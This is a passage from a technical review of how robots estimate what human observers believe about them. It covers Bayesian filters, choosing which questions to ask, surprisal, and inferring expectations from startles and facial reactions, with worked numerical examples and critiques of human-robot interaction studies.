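The researchers also hoped that modelling people's expectations of the robot would help the program work out where people were going. The program wasn't given the goal, so it inferred the goal and the person's model of the robot jointly, then summed over the models. They compared it with a simpler program that modelled people as treating the robot as a fixed obstacle. The simpler program did slightly better early in the walk and the joint one slightly better later, but the difference was not significant. Both programs nearly always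 gave the right goal a high probability by the time the participant approached it. The three goals were well apart, so the direction of travel may have provided most of the available information about the goal. Brooks and Szafir conclude that the benefit is unclear and needs testing in more complex situations.

The formula assumes that a person's view of the robot stays fixed. This is reasonable for participants who have just learned the strategy and practised with it, but it would fail for someone who thought the robot was switched off and then saw it move. Their early steps would fit one model and their later steps another, but the program would have to pick a single model for the whole walk.

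### Joining the two steps

Brooks and Szafir left the prediction step to future work, but they point out that Lee, Sha and Breazeal had already combined the two steps for a simpler belief. Their robot estimates whether a child telling it a story thinks the robot is listening. It predicts how the child's belief will change after new observations, then revises the prediction based on what the child does. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a two-way exchange in which the storyteller uses cues in speech to influence and infer the listener's attention, and the listener responds with its own signals. This inference is much easier than estimating a belief about goals or strategies because there are only two states to consider, listening or not.

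An earlier system combined both kinds of evidence without a proper Bayesian update. In *Sensitivity To Perceived Mutual Understanding In Human-Robot Collaborations*, Jacq, Magnan and colleagues (2018) had 47 people build a story with a robot by taking turns choosing story elements, such as a planet or a pirate. Before each of the robot's turns, the person predicted its choice. The robot kept a score for how strongly the person expected it to choose from each of eight themes. A theme's score rose when the robot chose from it, a rough prediction step, and when the person predicted that the robot would, a rough correction. The score also rose when the person chose from that theme, in case people expected the robot to share their tastes. The robot gave more weight to whichever of these three sources had been most consistent.

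Jacq and colleagues used the scores to make the robot predictable in one condition and surprising in another. The surprising robot made the interaction worse. But people preferred a robot that chose at random, so predictability wasn't what they most wanted in a storytelling partner.

Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, came closer to the filter with a robot that helps a person to cook in an online game. The two might each believe that fetching the plate is the other's job. The robot therefore estimates which plan the person has in mind for both of them, including what the person expects the robot to do. At each step it updates the probability of every candidate plan by

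P_new(plan) ∝ P(plan) × e^(−d/T) × λⁿ

Here d measures how far the person's movements differ from what the plan would lead them to do, and T sets how strongly a mismatch counts. This factor is the correction step. The number n is how often the robot has explained the plan to the person, and λ, which is greater than one, sets how much of an explanation the person retains. These form a simple prediction step, which accounts for what the robot has said but not for what the person could infer from watching the robot. When the probability that the person shares the robot's plan falls below a threshold, the robot explains what each of them should be doing.

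In Gao and colleagues' user study, the explanations improved both the teamwork and people's opinion of the robot. The researchers set T and λ by judgement, and suggest learning them from data. As written, their formula applies λⁿ at every time step, so a single explanation keeps raising the probability of the plan long after the person has heard it. A person who had forgotten or never accepted the explanation would have to act against the plan quite consistently to bring the estimate back down.

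Chen and colleagues simulated two cars, each either aggressive or cautious, approaching a crossing without signals. Many existing methods have each car assume that the other already knows its type. Suppose both are cautious but each believes the other is aggressive. Both may then brake, and a car that assumes its own caution is known will misread the other's braking. Cars that allowed for this error estimated each other's driving better and achieved higher rewards when they began with completely wrong beliefs about each other. But both cars started from a shared belief and saw the same actions, so each could calculate what the other believed about it. With a human driver, the car would have to estimate that belief too.

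Callaghan and colleagues have since combined the two steps, using several candidate models of a person. In their card-sorting task, the learner simulates how the teacher would revise their estimate of what the learner knows under each model, then reweights the models based on the cards the teacher places. The models differ in how much the teacher relies on resemblance. A teacher who relies on it heavily keeps showing cards that look like the rule and neglects those that would eliminate other rules. In two simulated sessions, the learner ended up assigning the right model a probability of 0.9 when the teacher was unbiased and 0.99 when the teacher was biased.

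These sessions show that the filter can find the right model when that model is on its list. The study with 30 people measured how informative the teaching was and how people rated the learner, but didn't test whether the filter finds the right model for a human teacher. Feedback can help a teacher even if it is based on a rough estimate of what the teacher believes. Callaghan and colleagues model a belief about what the agent knows, so their results don't directly cover beliefs about where a robot is going.

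*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* uses test answers to update a particle filter, which represents a distribution by weighted samples. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) also uses a particle filter, but to prepare a single fixed curriculum for all participants. The loop stays open because a person's answers do not change what they see next. Persiani and Hellström use an open-loop model, which needs no further outside input once the robot has it.

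The filters that combine the steps still rely on hand-written rules for how people learn and respond. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) tries to learn from data how a person's internal model changes while they share control of a robot. Its first tests, with 50 demonstrations in each environment, used simulated people because checking the inferred learning rule requires knowing the true one.

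Language models may help with the response rule. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together while seeing it from different sides, and the robot must infer the person's private target. For each possible target, a language model generates plausible actions and scores them against what the person has done. The robot uses these scores in place of P(r | m), so the designer doesn't have to compute a full plan for every target. However, the robot is still inferring what the person wants to build. A second-order version would have to generate the actions of someone who holds a particular belief about the robot.

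## What predictions and test answers reveal

To work back from a walker's path to what the walker expects of a robot, the correction step also has to model where the walker wants to go and how much they mind a detour. If the robot instead asks the observer to predict its next move, most of that modelling becomes unnecessary. The response rule is then the formula with which an observer predicts the agent:

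P(observer predicts a | b) = Σ_g P(a | s, g) × b(g)

This formula assumes that people name each move with a probability equal to how likely they think it is. Because the observer's own goals don't enter the formula, a prediction is the most direct evidence an agent can get about what the observer expects.

An observer can also make a prediction without putting the belief behind it into words. Someone who has watched a delivery robot may have a fair idea of how long a detour it will take to avoid mud but be unable to give a figure. They can still draw the path they expect. Asking for a prediction also reveals less to the observer than asking about goals. "Am I going to A?" would alert an observer who had never heard of A to the possibility.

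Any question can change the belief it is meant to measure, though. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) models a person who uses a robot's last few questions to infer what it has learned, and has the robot deliberately choose questions that convey this. A robot that asks only to measure a belief should therefore treat its own question as something the observer has seen, and run the prediction step on it. If the robot then gives the right answer, the belief changes again. Answering also requires the observer to stop and think, which is acceptable in a lesson but much less so in a corridor. This is why most of the work on test answers concerns teaching.

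### From a wrong answer to a set of beliefs

Lee, Simmons and Admoni describe a detailed program of this kind in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. In their example, a robot delivers packages on a grid. It loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for reaching a recharge station. The observer knows that these features matter but not how much, so the belief is about a list of reward weights w instead of a destination. Only the ratios between the weights affect what the robot does, so the researchers scale every list to length one, which turns each candidate into a point on a sphere. A particle is one of these points with a number for how much it counts.

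Suppose the robot takes two extra steps to get round a patch of mud. An observer who thought mud made no difference would have expected it to go straight through. The robot has accepted two extra steps to avoid one crossing, so

w_mud ≤ 2 w_step

Both weights are negative, so mud is at least twice as bad as a step. The boundary cuts the sphere in half, and the beliefs on one side fit what the robot did. This is a *half-space constraint*, with the general form w · (μ_robot − μ_expected) ≥ 0, where each μ counts the mud crossings, recharges and steps along a path.

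Next, two patches of mud lie in the robot's way, and going around them would take four extra steps. An observer who has learned only that the robot dislikes mud may well expect it to go around. The robot goes straight through, because the penalty for crossing is equivalent to only three steps. An observer who follows this reasoning can now place the mud penalty between two and four steps.

The robot then shows the observer a new grid and asks which path the robot would take. Suppose the observer draws a four-step detour around the mud, but the robot would cross it. Someone who believes the detour is the best path must think that crossing the mud is at least as bad as taking four steps, so the wrong answer implies the constraint w_mud ≤ 4 w_step. This is the opposite of what the second demonstration should have taught.

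Earlier versions of the program could not handle such an answer. They represented the observer's belief as the part of the sphere that satisfied every constraint so far. As Lee (2024) explains in *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations*, that model cannot reconcile two constraints that point in opposite directions. The particle filter avoids the problem by making beliefs on the wrong side less probable without ruling them out. It works as follows.

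1. Scatter particles over the beliefs the observer might hold at the start. The researchers assume people know that steps are costly.
2. After a demonstration or a wrong answer, work out the constraint. Particles on the side that fits keep their weight relative to each other. On the other side, multiply each weight by e^(−κd), where d grows from 0 at the boundary to 1 at the point furthest from it.
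3. If the total weight has fallen below a threshold, nearly all the particles conflict with the new evidence. Reset the filter by adding fresh particles, mostly on the side that fits.
4. Rescale the weights to add up to one. If a few particles now hold most of the weight, resample by drawing a new set in proportion to the weights and moving each particle slightly at random.

The program uses the effective sample size, 1/Σw², to determine when to resample. A hundred equally weighted particles have an effective size of 100. If one of them holds 90% of the weight and the others share the rest, the effective size is about 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a single belief. Resampling too often causes a similar problem, because copies of the same few particles replace the alternatives. The random movement helps prevent this. The reset comes from robot navigation, where a robot has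 to discard its old position estimate after someone picks it up and carries it elsewhere.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni set κ to 2 because it worked well in practice (*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency (Supplementary Material)*). With this value, even the belief furthest from the answer keeps 14% of its relative weight, and beliefs near the boundary hardly change. For example, a particle with the robot's true weights lies just on the wrong side of the constraint from the four-step detour (d ≈ 0.05) and keeps about 90%. A single wrong answer therefore does little to distinguish an observer who has the penalty for mud right from one who puts it slightly too high. This makes the filter tolerant of slips, but the robot needs several answers to locate a small misunderstanding.

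The filter applies the same update to demonstrations and answers, although only a demonstration can change what the observer believes. The program also can't distinguish an observer who is unsure of the penalty for mud from one who is sure of a value that the robot doesn't know, because it keeps everything in one set of particles. This difference may not matter much for planning the next lesson, but it would matter when a robot is about to cross someone's path.

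To choose what to show next, the program samples 25 well-separated beliefs from the filter. It computes the path an observer with each belief would expect, then searches for a demonstration that differs from those paths by one new constraint at a time. The researchers computed the best behaviour for 2,500 possible beliefs in advance so that the program could choose demonstrations during a lesson.

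### Does closing the loop help people predict the robot?

An earlier version chose demonstrations in a similar way but did not check what people had learned from them. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) compared that version with a standard method that ignores what the observer already believes. The standard method only considers alternatives in which the robot makes one odd move and then carries on correctly. People are unlikely to imagine such paths, because they would expect a robot that avoids mud to avoid it throughout.

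The study recruited 216 people and analysed data from 212. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each of three tasks, then predicted the robot's path in new grids. Neither way of choosing demonstrations was better overall. People taught with the new method did better on hard questions (44% correct against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%), and they reported more mental effort. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024) later reanalysed the same data and found that both differences in test scores were significant in only one of the three tasks.

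The 2022 study also tested a measure of how hard a question is for a particular observer. The measure uses the share of the observer's possible beliefs that would lead them to the right path. Participants correctly answered 86% of the questions rated easy, 71% of those rated medium and 40% of those rated hard. But the researchers assumed the same beliefs for everyone, namely that participants knew which features were good and which were bad. The result therefore shows that the measure can predict which questions people in general find hard, but not that the program knew what any one person believed.

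Lee, Simmons and Admoni suspected that the fixed sequence had moved on from the early lessons too quickly, so their 2024 study added tests during the teaching. They recruited 206 people online and removed two, which left 68 in each of three conditions. Each participant learned about the delivery robot and a harder case, in which a robot could fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for its later steps. In every condition, the median number of demonstrations and tests was 11 for delivery and 22 for the skateboard. Afterwards, participants predicted the robot's path in six new grids per task. The researchers scored these predictions by *regret*, the difference in reward between the best path and the one the participant drew.

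| Condition | What participants received | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | Demonstrations and tests, with the right answer after a mistake | 0.29 |
| Full loop | As in the partial loop, plus a remedial demonstration and further tests after a mistake | 0.24 |

The full loop reduced regret by 43% compared with the open loop (p = 0.027). The partial loop did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the skateboard task, where regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with the open loop. This is plausible, because people had less to gain from extra help with the easier task. However, the supplement reports that the researchers first scored answers as right or wrong, found no significant differences, and then used regret. Regret is arguably the better measure because it gives credit for near misses, but the p-value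 is less convincing if they chose regret after seeing the first result.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ between conditions (p = 0.41), so a robot that asked people whether they understood it would have missed the improvement that the test answers showed. The tests also had a drawback. In the skateboard task, people rated the partial loop less usable than the open one (2.64 against 3.21 out of 5). Some wanted more demonstrations, and the researchers suggest that people get frustrated when a test exposes a gap in their understanding and no further teaching follows.

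It is hard to say how much the particle filter contributed to the result. Participants in the full loop practised on tests, saw corrections and received remedial lessons, any of which could have helped even if the filter was a poor guide to what they believed. A program that repeated every failed lesson, with no model of the learner, might have done as well. To test the filter itself, researchers would need it to predict each answer before the participant gave it. Lee, Simmons and Admoni have published their data, so researchers may be able to do this with the existing answers.

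### The reasoning behind an answer

Two people can draw the same path for different reasons. One may have worked out how heavily mud is penalized, while the other may have copied a demonstration that looked similar. The filter uses both answers as evidence about the reward weights, although the copied path provides little.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* collected people's reasons as well as their predictions. The study divided 39 participants into three groups. One only predicted the robot's path in each practice test, and another also explained its predictions. The third first saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained a better one. All three groups took a test straight after the lesson, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test.

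The abstract suggests that wrong examples and explanations help people remember how the robot behaves. By the second test, average scores had improved slightly in the two groups that gave explanations and declined in the other. But these differences were not significant for correct answers (p = 0.59) or regret (p = 0.23), and each group had only 8 to 12 people at the second test. The groups also did not differ significantly in their scores on either test or in how much they felt the lessons had helped. The study provides little evidence of a useful effect, but it is too small to rule one out.

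The explanations themselves are more informative. Two coders sorted 363 of them and agreed moderately well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.63). Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly reasoned about the advantages and disadvantages of features such as mud, two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and the other eight mainly restated the task, commented on how confident or confused they were, or fitted no category. The filter assumes that learners reason about features, and these figures support that for a majority of them, at least when someone asks them to justify their answers. One participant, though, explained an answer as "testing my theory of green's value", where green marked the recharge station. This person was using the test to experiment, but the filter would have treated the answer as a statement of belief.

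The wrong paths in this study came from the most common mistakes in Lee, Simmons and Admoni's data. Where no single wrong path was common enough, the study grouped paths that implied the same misconception. For example, two routes through different mud squares might both imply that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps. A designer could use the same method to list observer types based on mistakes people actually make.

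### Estimating predictions without asking

If asking is too disruptive, the robot could try to learn in advance what people tend to predict. Parekh and colleagues train a neural network to do this, based on their hypothesis that people recognise coarse patterns such as "merging". One part of the network compresses the recent movements of the robot and the person into one of a few codes. Another part takes the code and a position and produces the robot's next few moves from there. Because there are so few codes, each has to represent a general kind of behaviour. On a simulated motorway, three of them came to represent merging left, merging right and staying in lane.

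Parekh and colleagues tested the network on 22 people, who completed ten trials in each of two simulated environments. In each trial, participants watched four complete interactions and part of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three moves from five starting positions. The network matched their predictions more closely (p < 0.01) than a similar network with continuous codes, which can represent finer differences. Few studies in this area have collected such direct evidence of people's expectations. The researchers did not compare the network with inverse planning, the usual model of an observer, so it is unclear whether the network improves on it.

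It's also unclear why the coarse network did better. Its training data contained no human predictions. Both networks learned to reproduce what the robot actually did, so the coarse one may have matched people's predictions more closely just because it was better at predicting the robot. The coarse network also predicted the cars' actual movements better in a further test on recordings of real traffic, which fits this explanation. The researchers present that result as support for their hypothesis about people, but the recordings don't include what any driver expected. A network could match the cars' movements perfectly and still be wrong about what drivers expected, if the drivers misjudged those movements.

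The method also gives the same estimate for everyone who sees the same movements, so it cannot replace asking observers questions when they start with different expectations. It could, however, supply the candidate predictions for a filter that then learns from one person's answers.

### Choosing which question to ask

A question is useful to the agent if different observer types would answer it differently. The agent can measure its uncertainty about the observer's type in bits, using *entropy*, H = −Σ w(m) log₂ w(m). Two equally likely types give one bit, and certainty gives zero. A question's usefulness can then be measured by its *information gain*, which is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability. *APRICOT* (2024) uses this formula to choose yes-or-no questions about a user's preferences.

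The robot that has veered left once considers two types of observer equally likely, a neutral one who is now 67% sure of A and one who expected B and is now 18% sure of A. This uncertainty has an entropy of 1 bit. The robot could ask where the observer thinks it is going. If the answer is "B", which has probability 0.58, the weights become 0.29 for the neutral type and 0.71 for the other, and the entropy falls to 0.87 bits. If the answer is "A", the weights become 0.79 and 0.21, and the entropy falls to 0.75 bits. The average entropy after the question is 0.82 bits, so the robot expects to gain 0.18 bits by asking.

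The robot could also ask the observer to predict its next move, using the same probabilities as before (0.8 for veering left if it wants A and 0.4 if it wants B). Or it could ask about a later fork, where it would turn left with probability 0.95 on the way to A and 0.05 on the way to B.

| Question | Neutral observer | Observer who expected B | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where am I going? | "A" with probability 0.67 | "A" with probability 0.18 | 0.18 bits |
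| Will I veer left again or go straight on? | "Left" with probability 0.67 | "Left" with probability 0.47 | 0.03 bits |
| Which way will I turn at the fork? | "Left" with probability 0.65 | "Left" with probability 0.21 | 0.15 bits |

Asking about the robot's next move reveals almost nothing about which goal the observer thinks it has, because the robot might easily veer left on the way to either one. Asking what it will do at the fork reveals most of what a direct question about the goal would, without naming any goals. An agent that asks for predictions should therefore ask about situations in which its possible goals would lead it to behave differently, even if it isn't in one at the moment.

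Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, look for such situations systematically. In their example, a worker used to an old robot has to start working with a new one, which may topple over unless it lowers its torso and tucks in its arm before moving. The new robot doesn't know which requirements the worker is aware of, so it has four candidate models of the worker's belief. It asks how the worker would get it from one room to another. Someone who knows of neither requirement would just tell it to move, while someone who knows of one would first have it crouch or tuck in its arm. The paper gives a different plan for each model, so a single answer would identify the right one. But as the paper defines the actions, tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so "tuck, then move" would satisfy both a worker who knew of both requirements and one who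 knew only about the arm, and that answer might not distinguish them.

With n such uncertainties, there are 2ⁿ candidate models, which soon become too many to compare one by one. Grover and colleagues look for a *distinguishing query*, a task whose solution depends on one uncertain requirement. Ideally, the task is solvable only if the person is unaware of the requirement, so a yes or no answer shows whether they know about it. They aim to identify the model with at most n questions. Their method assumes that the person's belief is among the candidates and, in places, that the person plans perfectly. The particle filter does not assume perfect planning because it allows for mistakes.

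The agent must also decide whether to ask at all. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks about a person's goal when the entropy of its estimate exceeds a penalty for interrupting. This rule can lead to too many questions, because the robot may be very uncertain and still have no question that would help much. The robot in the example has one bit of uncertainty, and its best question removes less than a fifth of it.

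*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead compares the expected reward from acting now with the expected reward from asking first, minus a penalty for asking. The paper is about an assistant that is unsure what to do for someone, but the same comparison works for an observer's beliefs about a robot. Suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 1 unit for announcing its goal, and a penalty of 4 units for carrying on silently if the observer expected B, or nothing otherwise. Without asking, the robot should announce its goal, since carrying on silently would bring an average penalty of 2 units. If it first asks where the observer thinks it is going, it can skip the announcement when it hears "A", which lowers its expected penalty to 0.94. The question is worth asking only if the penalty for asking is less than 0.06 units.

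So a robot that can state its goal in a few words should usually do that. Questions are more useful when a short statement wouldn't correct the observer's belief, as with the trade-off between mud and extra steps, or when a full explanation would take so long that the robot needs to know which part the observer has missed.

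## What surprise and other reactions reveal

An observer who jumps when a robot turns shows, without being asked, that they expected something else. To use such a reaction in the correction step, the agent has to work out how surprising its move would be to each type of observer.

### Two measures of surprise

The *surprisal* of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer gave it beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, one with a probability of one quarter carries 2 bits, and a certain event carries none. For a move a, the probability comes from the formula with which the observer predicts the agent:

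surprisal(a) = −log₂ Σ_g P(a | s, g) × b(g)

where b is the observer's belief just before the move.

In the running example, the robot has veered left once and the observer has said "it is going to B". The robot now gives a weight of 0.29 to the neutral type of observer, who is 67% sure of A, and 0.71 to the type that expected B, who is 18% sure of A. The robot then turns sharply. Both types give this turn a probability of 0.9 if the robot wants A and 0.1 if it wants B. The turn's overall probability is therefore about 0.63 for the neutral type, or 0.66 bits of surprisal, and about 0.245 for the type that expected B, or 2.03 bits.

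*Bayesian surprise* measures how far the event moved the observer's belief:

Σ_g b_new(g) × log₂ (b_new(g) / b_old(g))

The turn raises the neutral observer's belief in A from 0.67 to 0.95, a Bayesian surprise of 0.34 bits. It raises the other observer's belief from 0.18 to 0.67, a surprise of 0.82 bits.

Both figures are smaller than the surprisal. The remainder is the surprisal the move would still have for someone who knew the goal, averaged over the goals using the new belief. This remainder can be the whole surprisal. Suppose the robot occasionally stops for no reason, with a probability of 0.02 whichever goal it has. The stop has 5.6 bits of surprisal for every observer but no Bayesian surprise, because it is equally likely under both goals. It may well startle people, but their reactions won't help the robot tell the two types apart.

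### From a startle to an earlier expectation

The agent also needs a response rule that links surprisal to visible behaviour. Suppose the sharp turn visibly startles a neutral observer with probability 0.1 and an observer who expected B with probability 0.6. These illustrative numbers fit a rule in which each extra bit of surprisal multiplies the odds of a startle by about 6.7, but a designer would have to measure the real relationship.

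If the observer startles, the products are 0.29 × 0.1 ≈ 0.03 for the neutral type and 0.71 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43 for the type that expected B, so the weight of the second type rises from 0.71 to 0.94. A calm reaction is also evidence, because it gives products of 0.26 and 0.28 and lowers that weight from 0.71 to 0.52, which leaves the robot undecided between the two types.

| Event | Neutral: belief in A | Neutral: weight | Expected B: belief in A | Expected B: weight | Mean belief in A |
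|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Robot turns sharply | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| If the observer startles | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| If the observer stays calm | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The startle is evidence of what the observer expected before the turn. But the observer has also learned from the turn, and someone who expected B now thinks A more likely. A robot that overlooked this would combine the new weights with the old beliefs and estimate the observer's belief in A at 0.21 instead of 0.68. It might then stop to explain a misunderstanding that the turn had largely cleared up.

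A program that uses startles therefore has to keep the old beliefs until the reaction arrives. The filter scores an observer's answer to a question against the beliefs after the latest move, but it has to score a startle against the beliefs before that move. If it used the updated beliefs, it would calculate a surprisal of only 0.66 bits for the observer who expected B, and would wrongly treat a startle from this observer as unlikely.

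### What people infer from a reaction

People make similar inferences about one another. The review *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* describes this as "reverse appraisal", because it works back from an emotion to the beliefs and desires behind it:

P(b, d | e, o) ∝ P(e | b, d, o) × P(b, d)

Here e is the emotion, o the outcome, b what the person believed and d what they wanted. This adds desires to the correction step. Desires matter because someone who frowns when the robot turns may have expected it to go the other way, or may have expected the turn and disliked it.

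Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested how well people separate beliefs from desires. Participants read about Grace, who learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on a safe flight. Participants learned whether John had died, saw a photograph of Grace's reaction, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of belief and desire was. The researchers had made her expression by blending basic ones. It was mainly positive if she got what she wanted and mainly negative if she didn't, with surprise mixed in if the outcome contradicted her belief.

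The 52 participants in the first experiment could tell what Grace wanted but usually not what she had believed. They rated the right combination above the other three in only two of the eight versions. People who saw the faces without the story could pick out the surprise. But when another 45 people rated how well each face suited each combination, their ratings were nearly the same whether or not Grace had expected the outcome. In the filter's terms, the reaction was about equally probable under either belief, so it could barely shift the weights between them. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may interpret surprise mixed with joy or distress as simply stronger joy or distress.

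Participants did much better when they also saw how Grace reacted to the outcome she was expecting, before she learned the real one. If she looked happy and then sad, she had presumably been wrong. After seeing both faces, 57 new participants rated the right combination highest in all eight versions. When the researchers repeated the experiment with unblended faces, participants succeeded in 11 of 12 versions. In the exception, Grace wanted John dead, thought he was safe, and looked simply surprised when he died. People may have learned little from her surprise because they think anyone might look shocked at a death.

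This suggests that a robot should record the observer's face both before and after it moves. If a walker looks relaxed as the robot approaches a fork and alarmed once it has turned, that change is better evidence than the alarm alone.

When people infer what someone believed, her actions can outweigh her facial expression. In later experiments, Grace puts a white powder in John's coffee, which she believes is either sugar or poison. In some versions, the researchers gave her the expression of someone who wanted John to live but thought the powder was poison. Although she looked surprised that he survived, participants concluded that she had thought it was sugar, because otherwise her action made no sense. They still failed to recover beliefs that didn't fit her action when Wu and colleagues showed them both of her reactions.

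A Bayesian model matched participants' ratings closely in every experiment (correlations of at least 0.95), but the researchers took the model's probabilities for each face from other participants' ratings. The match shows that people reason consistently from their assumptions about faces, but not that those assumptions are right. Nobody in the study held Grace's beliefs, and in most experiments the researchers composed her expressions themselves.

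Children learn to make these inferences gradually. In *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events*, Wu and Schulz (2017) tested 122 children with an average age of five. The children could tell what a character wanted when her expression stayed positive or stayed negative, but not reliably what she believed. The older children could tell both when her expression changed. The children in *Children's ability to infer beliefs and desires from emotional reactions*, who were about six, also used such changes, but did not take a surprised face as a sign of a false belief. Even infants respond to surprise in some way. *Expecting the Unexpected* reports that infants of 12 to 18 months look longer at an improbable outcome than at a probable one, but this difference shrinks or reverses after someone else has shown surprise.

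Surprise can also reveal what someone thinks of another person's abilities. In *You're surprised at her success?*, Asaba, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked 67 adults which of two students was better at throwing, kicking, maths or spelling. Both students had the same result, but only one surprised their teacher. When both had succeeded, adults chose the student who had not surprised the teacher 92% of the time. When both had failed, they chose the one who had surprised the teacher 93% of the time.

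Surprisal explains the reversal. Suppose the teacher gives Adam a 90% chance of success and Kyle a 30% chance. A success then has a surprisal of 0.15 bits for Adam and 1.74 for Kyle, while a failure has a surprisal of 3.32 bits for Adam and 0.51 for Kyle. Similarly, an observer who is startled when a robot picks up an egg without breaking it probably thought the robot was clumsy.

Asaba and colleagues also tested 28 children aged four to nine. The older half chose correctly in 98% of the successes and 77% of the failures, while the younger half did no better than chance. But the researchers told participants which result had surprised the teacher, so these experiments tested whether people can reason from surprise, not whether they can recognize it.

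### Detecting reactions automatically

A robot has to detect a person's reaction in a video before it can reason from that reaction. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a neural network to do this. They recorded 17 people watching a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Participants earned more when the taxi scored more, so they had reason to care how it did, but nobody asked them to teach it or show their feelings. Software extracted head movements and facial muscle activity from the recordings. The network learned to use the reactions just before and after an event to estimate which of the three events had occurred.

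To find out how much the faces revealed, the six researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and tried to rank the events by reward. On a scale where 1 is the right order, −1 the reverse and 0 what guessing would give, they averaged 0.21. Individual scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57, and only one person did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. The network also did better than chance on new recordings of the same 17 people (p = 0.002). In a live test with ten new people, the taxi used their reactions to update its probabilities for the possible reward rankings. In nine of the ten cases, it scored higher than a taxi driving at random would have. In seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to a ranking that leads to the best behaviour.

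This network estimates what observers want, not what they expect. Someone who grimaces at a crash dislikes crashes, whether or not they saw this one coming. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model changes in what people expect of the taxi, and that doing so might improve the results. Training a network to recognise expectations would require knowing what each person expected, which is harder to record than the taxi's score.

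More recent work has mostly tried to detect robot errors. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as a mismatch between the user's mental model of the interaction and what the robot does. By this definition, a robot that correctly turns towards A makes an error if the user expected it to turn towards B, so an error detector could also detect broken expectations.

The detectors work best on people whose reactions they were trained on. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a camera worn on the neck to reconstruct facial expressions from the chin area. This method detected robot errors better than standard face-tracking software or ordinary video, and generalised especially well to new data from the same participant. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports that its models generalise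 across one person's interactions, but does not test them on new people.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that required this harder test. One task used webcam recordings of 45 people watching 46 short videos, 40 of which showed a robot or a person failing at something. Competitors had to tell from the viewer's face whether the video contained a failure. The organisers trained a neural network as a baseline and tested it on nine people who were not in the training data. Its scores imply that it correctly labelled 259 of the 283 recordings of people watching a failure, but only 4 of the 43 others. It therefore predicted a failure about 91% of the time whether or not there was one, so a robot could learn almost nothing from its predictions.

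The other task came closer to estimating a belief. In it, 29 people watched videos that stopped just before the outcome and predicted whether things would end well or badly. Competitors tried to infer these predictions from about two seconds of the viewer's face. Given one recording of a person who predicted trouble and one of a person who didn't, the baseline ranked the two correctly about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Three teams beat the baseline in at least one task, but the paper does not report by how much. The results so far give little reason to think a robot could read a stranger's expectations from a webcam.

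An agent can also use the observer's brain signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and when a person notices an error, the recording often shows a characteristic change within a fraction of a second, called the *error-related potential*. This change is harder to suppress than a frown. But the observer has to wear electrodes, and the signal indicates only that something seemed wrong, not what the observer had expected instead.

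### Other causes of a startle

Stiber and colleagues built a robot that made coffee in a university hallway for about three weeks, without an experimenter present. It served 49 people in 39 sessions and made 43 errors, some of them deliberate. People reacted consistently to the errors, but also to each other, their phones and their surroundings. They laughed at 35% of the errors, but in 33% of the sessions they also laughed when nothing was going wrong. The second figure covers whole sessions, which lasted over five minutes on average, so laughter may still have been more frequent around errors. But a robot that took every laugh as a sign of a mistake would often be wrong, especially with groups, who produced more signals of every kind.

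Three variations on the running example can show how much such complications matter. In each, the type that expected B has a starting weight of 0.71. In the first, the sharp turn makes the robot's motor screech, which startles half of all observers regardless of what they expected. In the second, there is an even chance that the observer was looking away and missed the turn. In the third, the robot relies on a detector that catches 70% of startles and raises a false alarm in 20% of cases without one.

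| Situation | Chance of a startle or alarm: neutral | Chance of a startle or alarm: expected B | Weight of "expected B" after a startle or alarm | Weight of "expected B" after none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complications | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Screeching motor | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Observer may have missed the turn | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Imperfect detector | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

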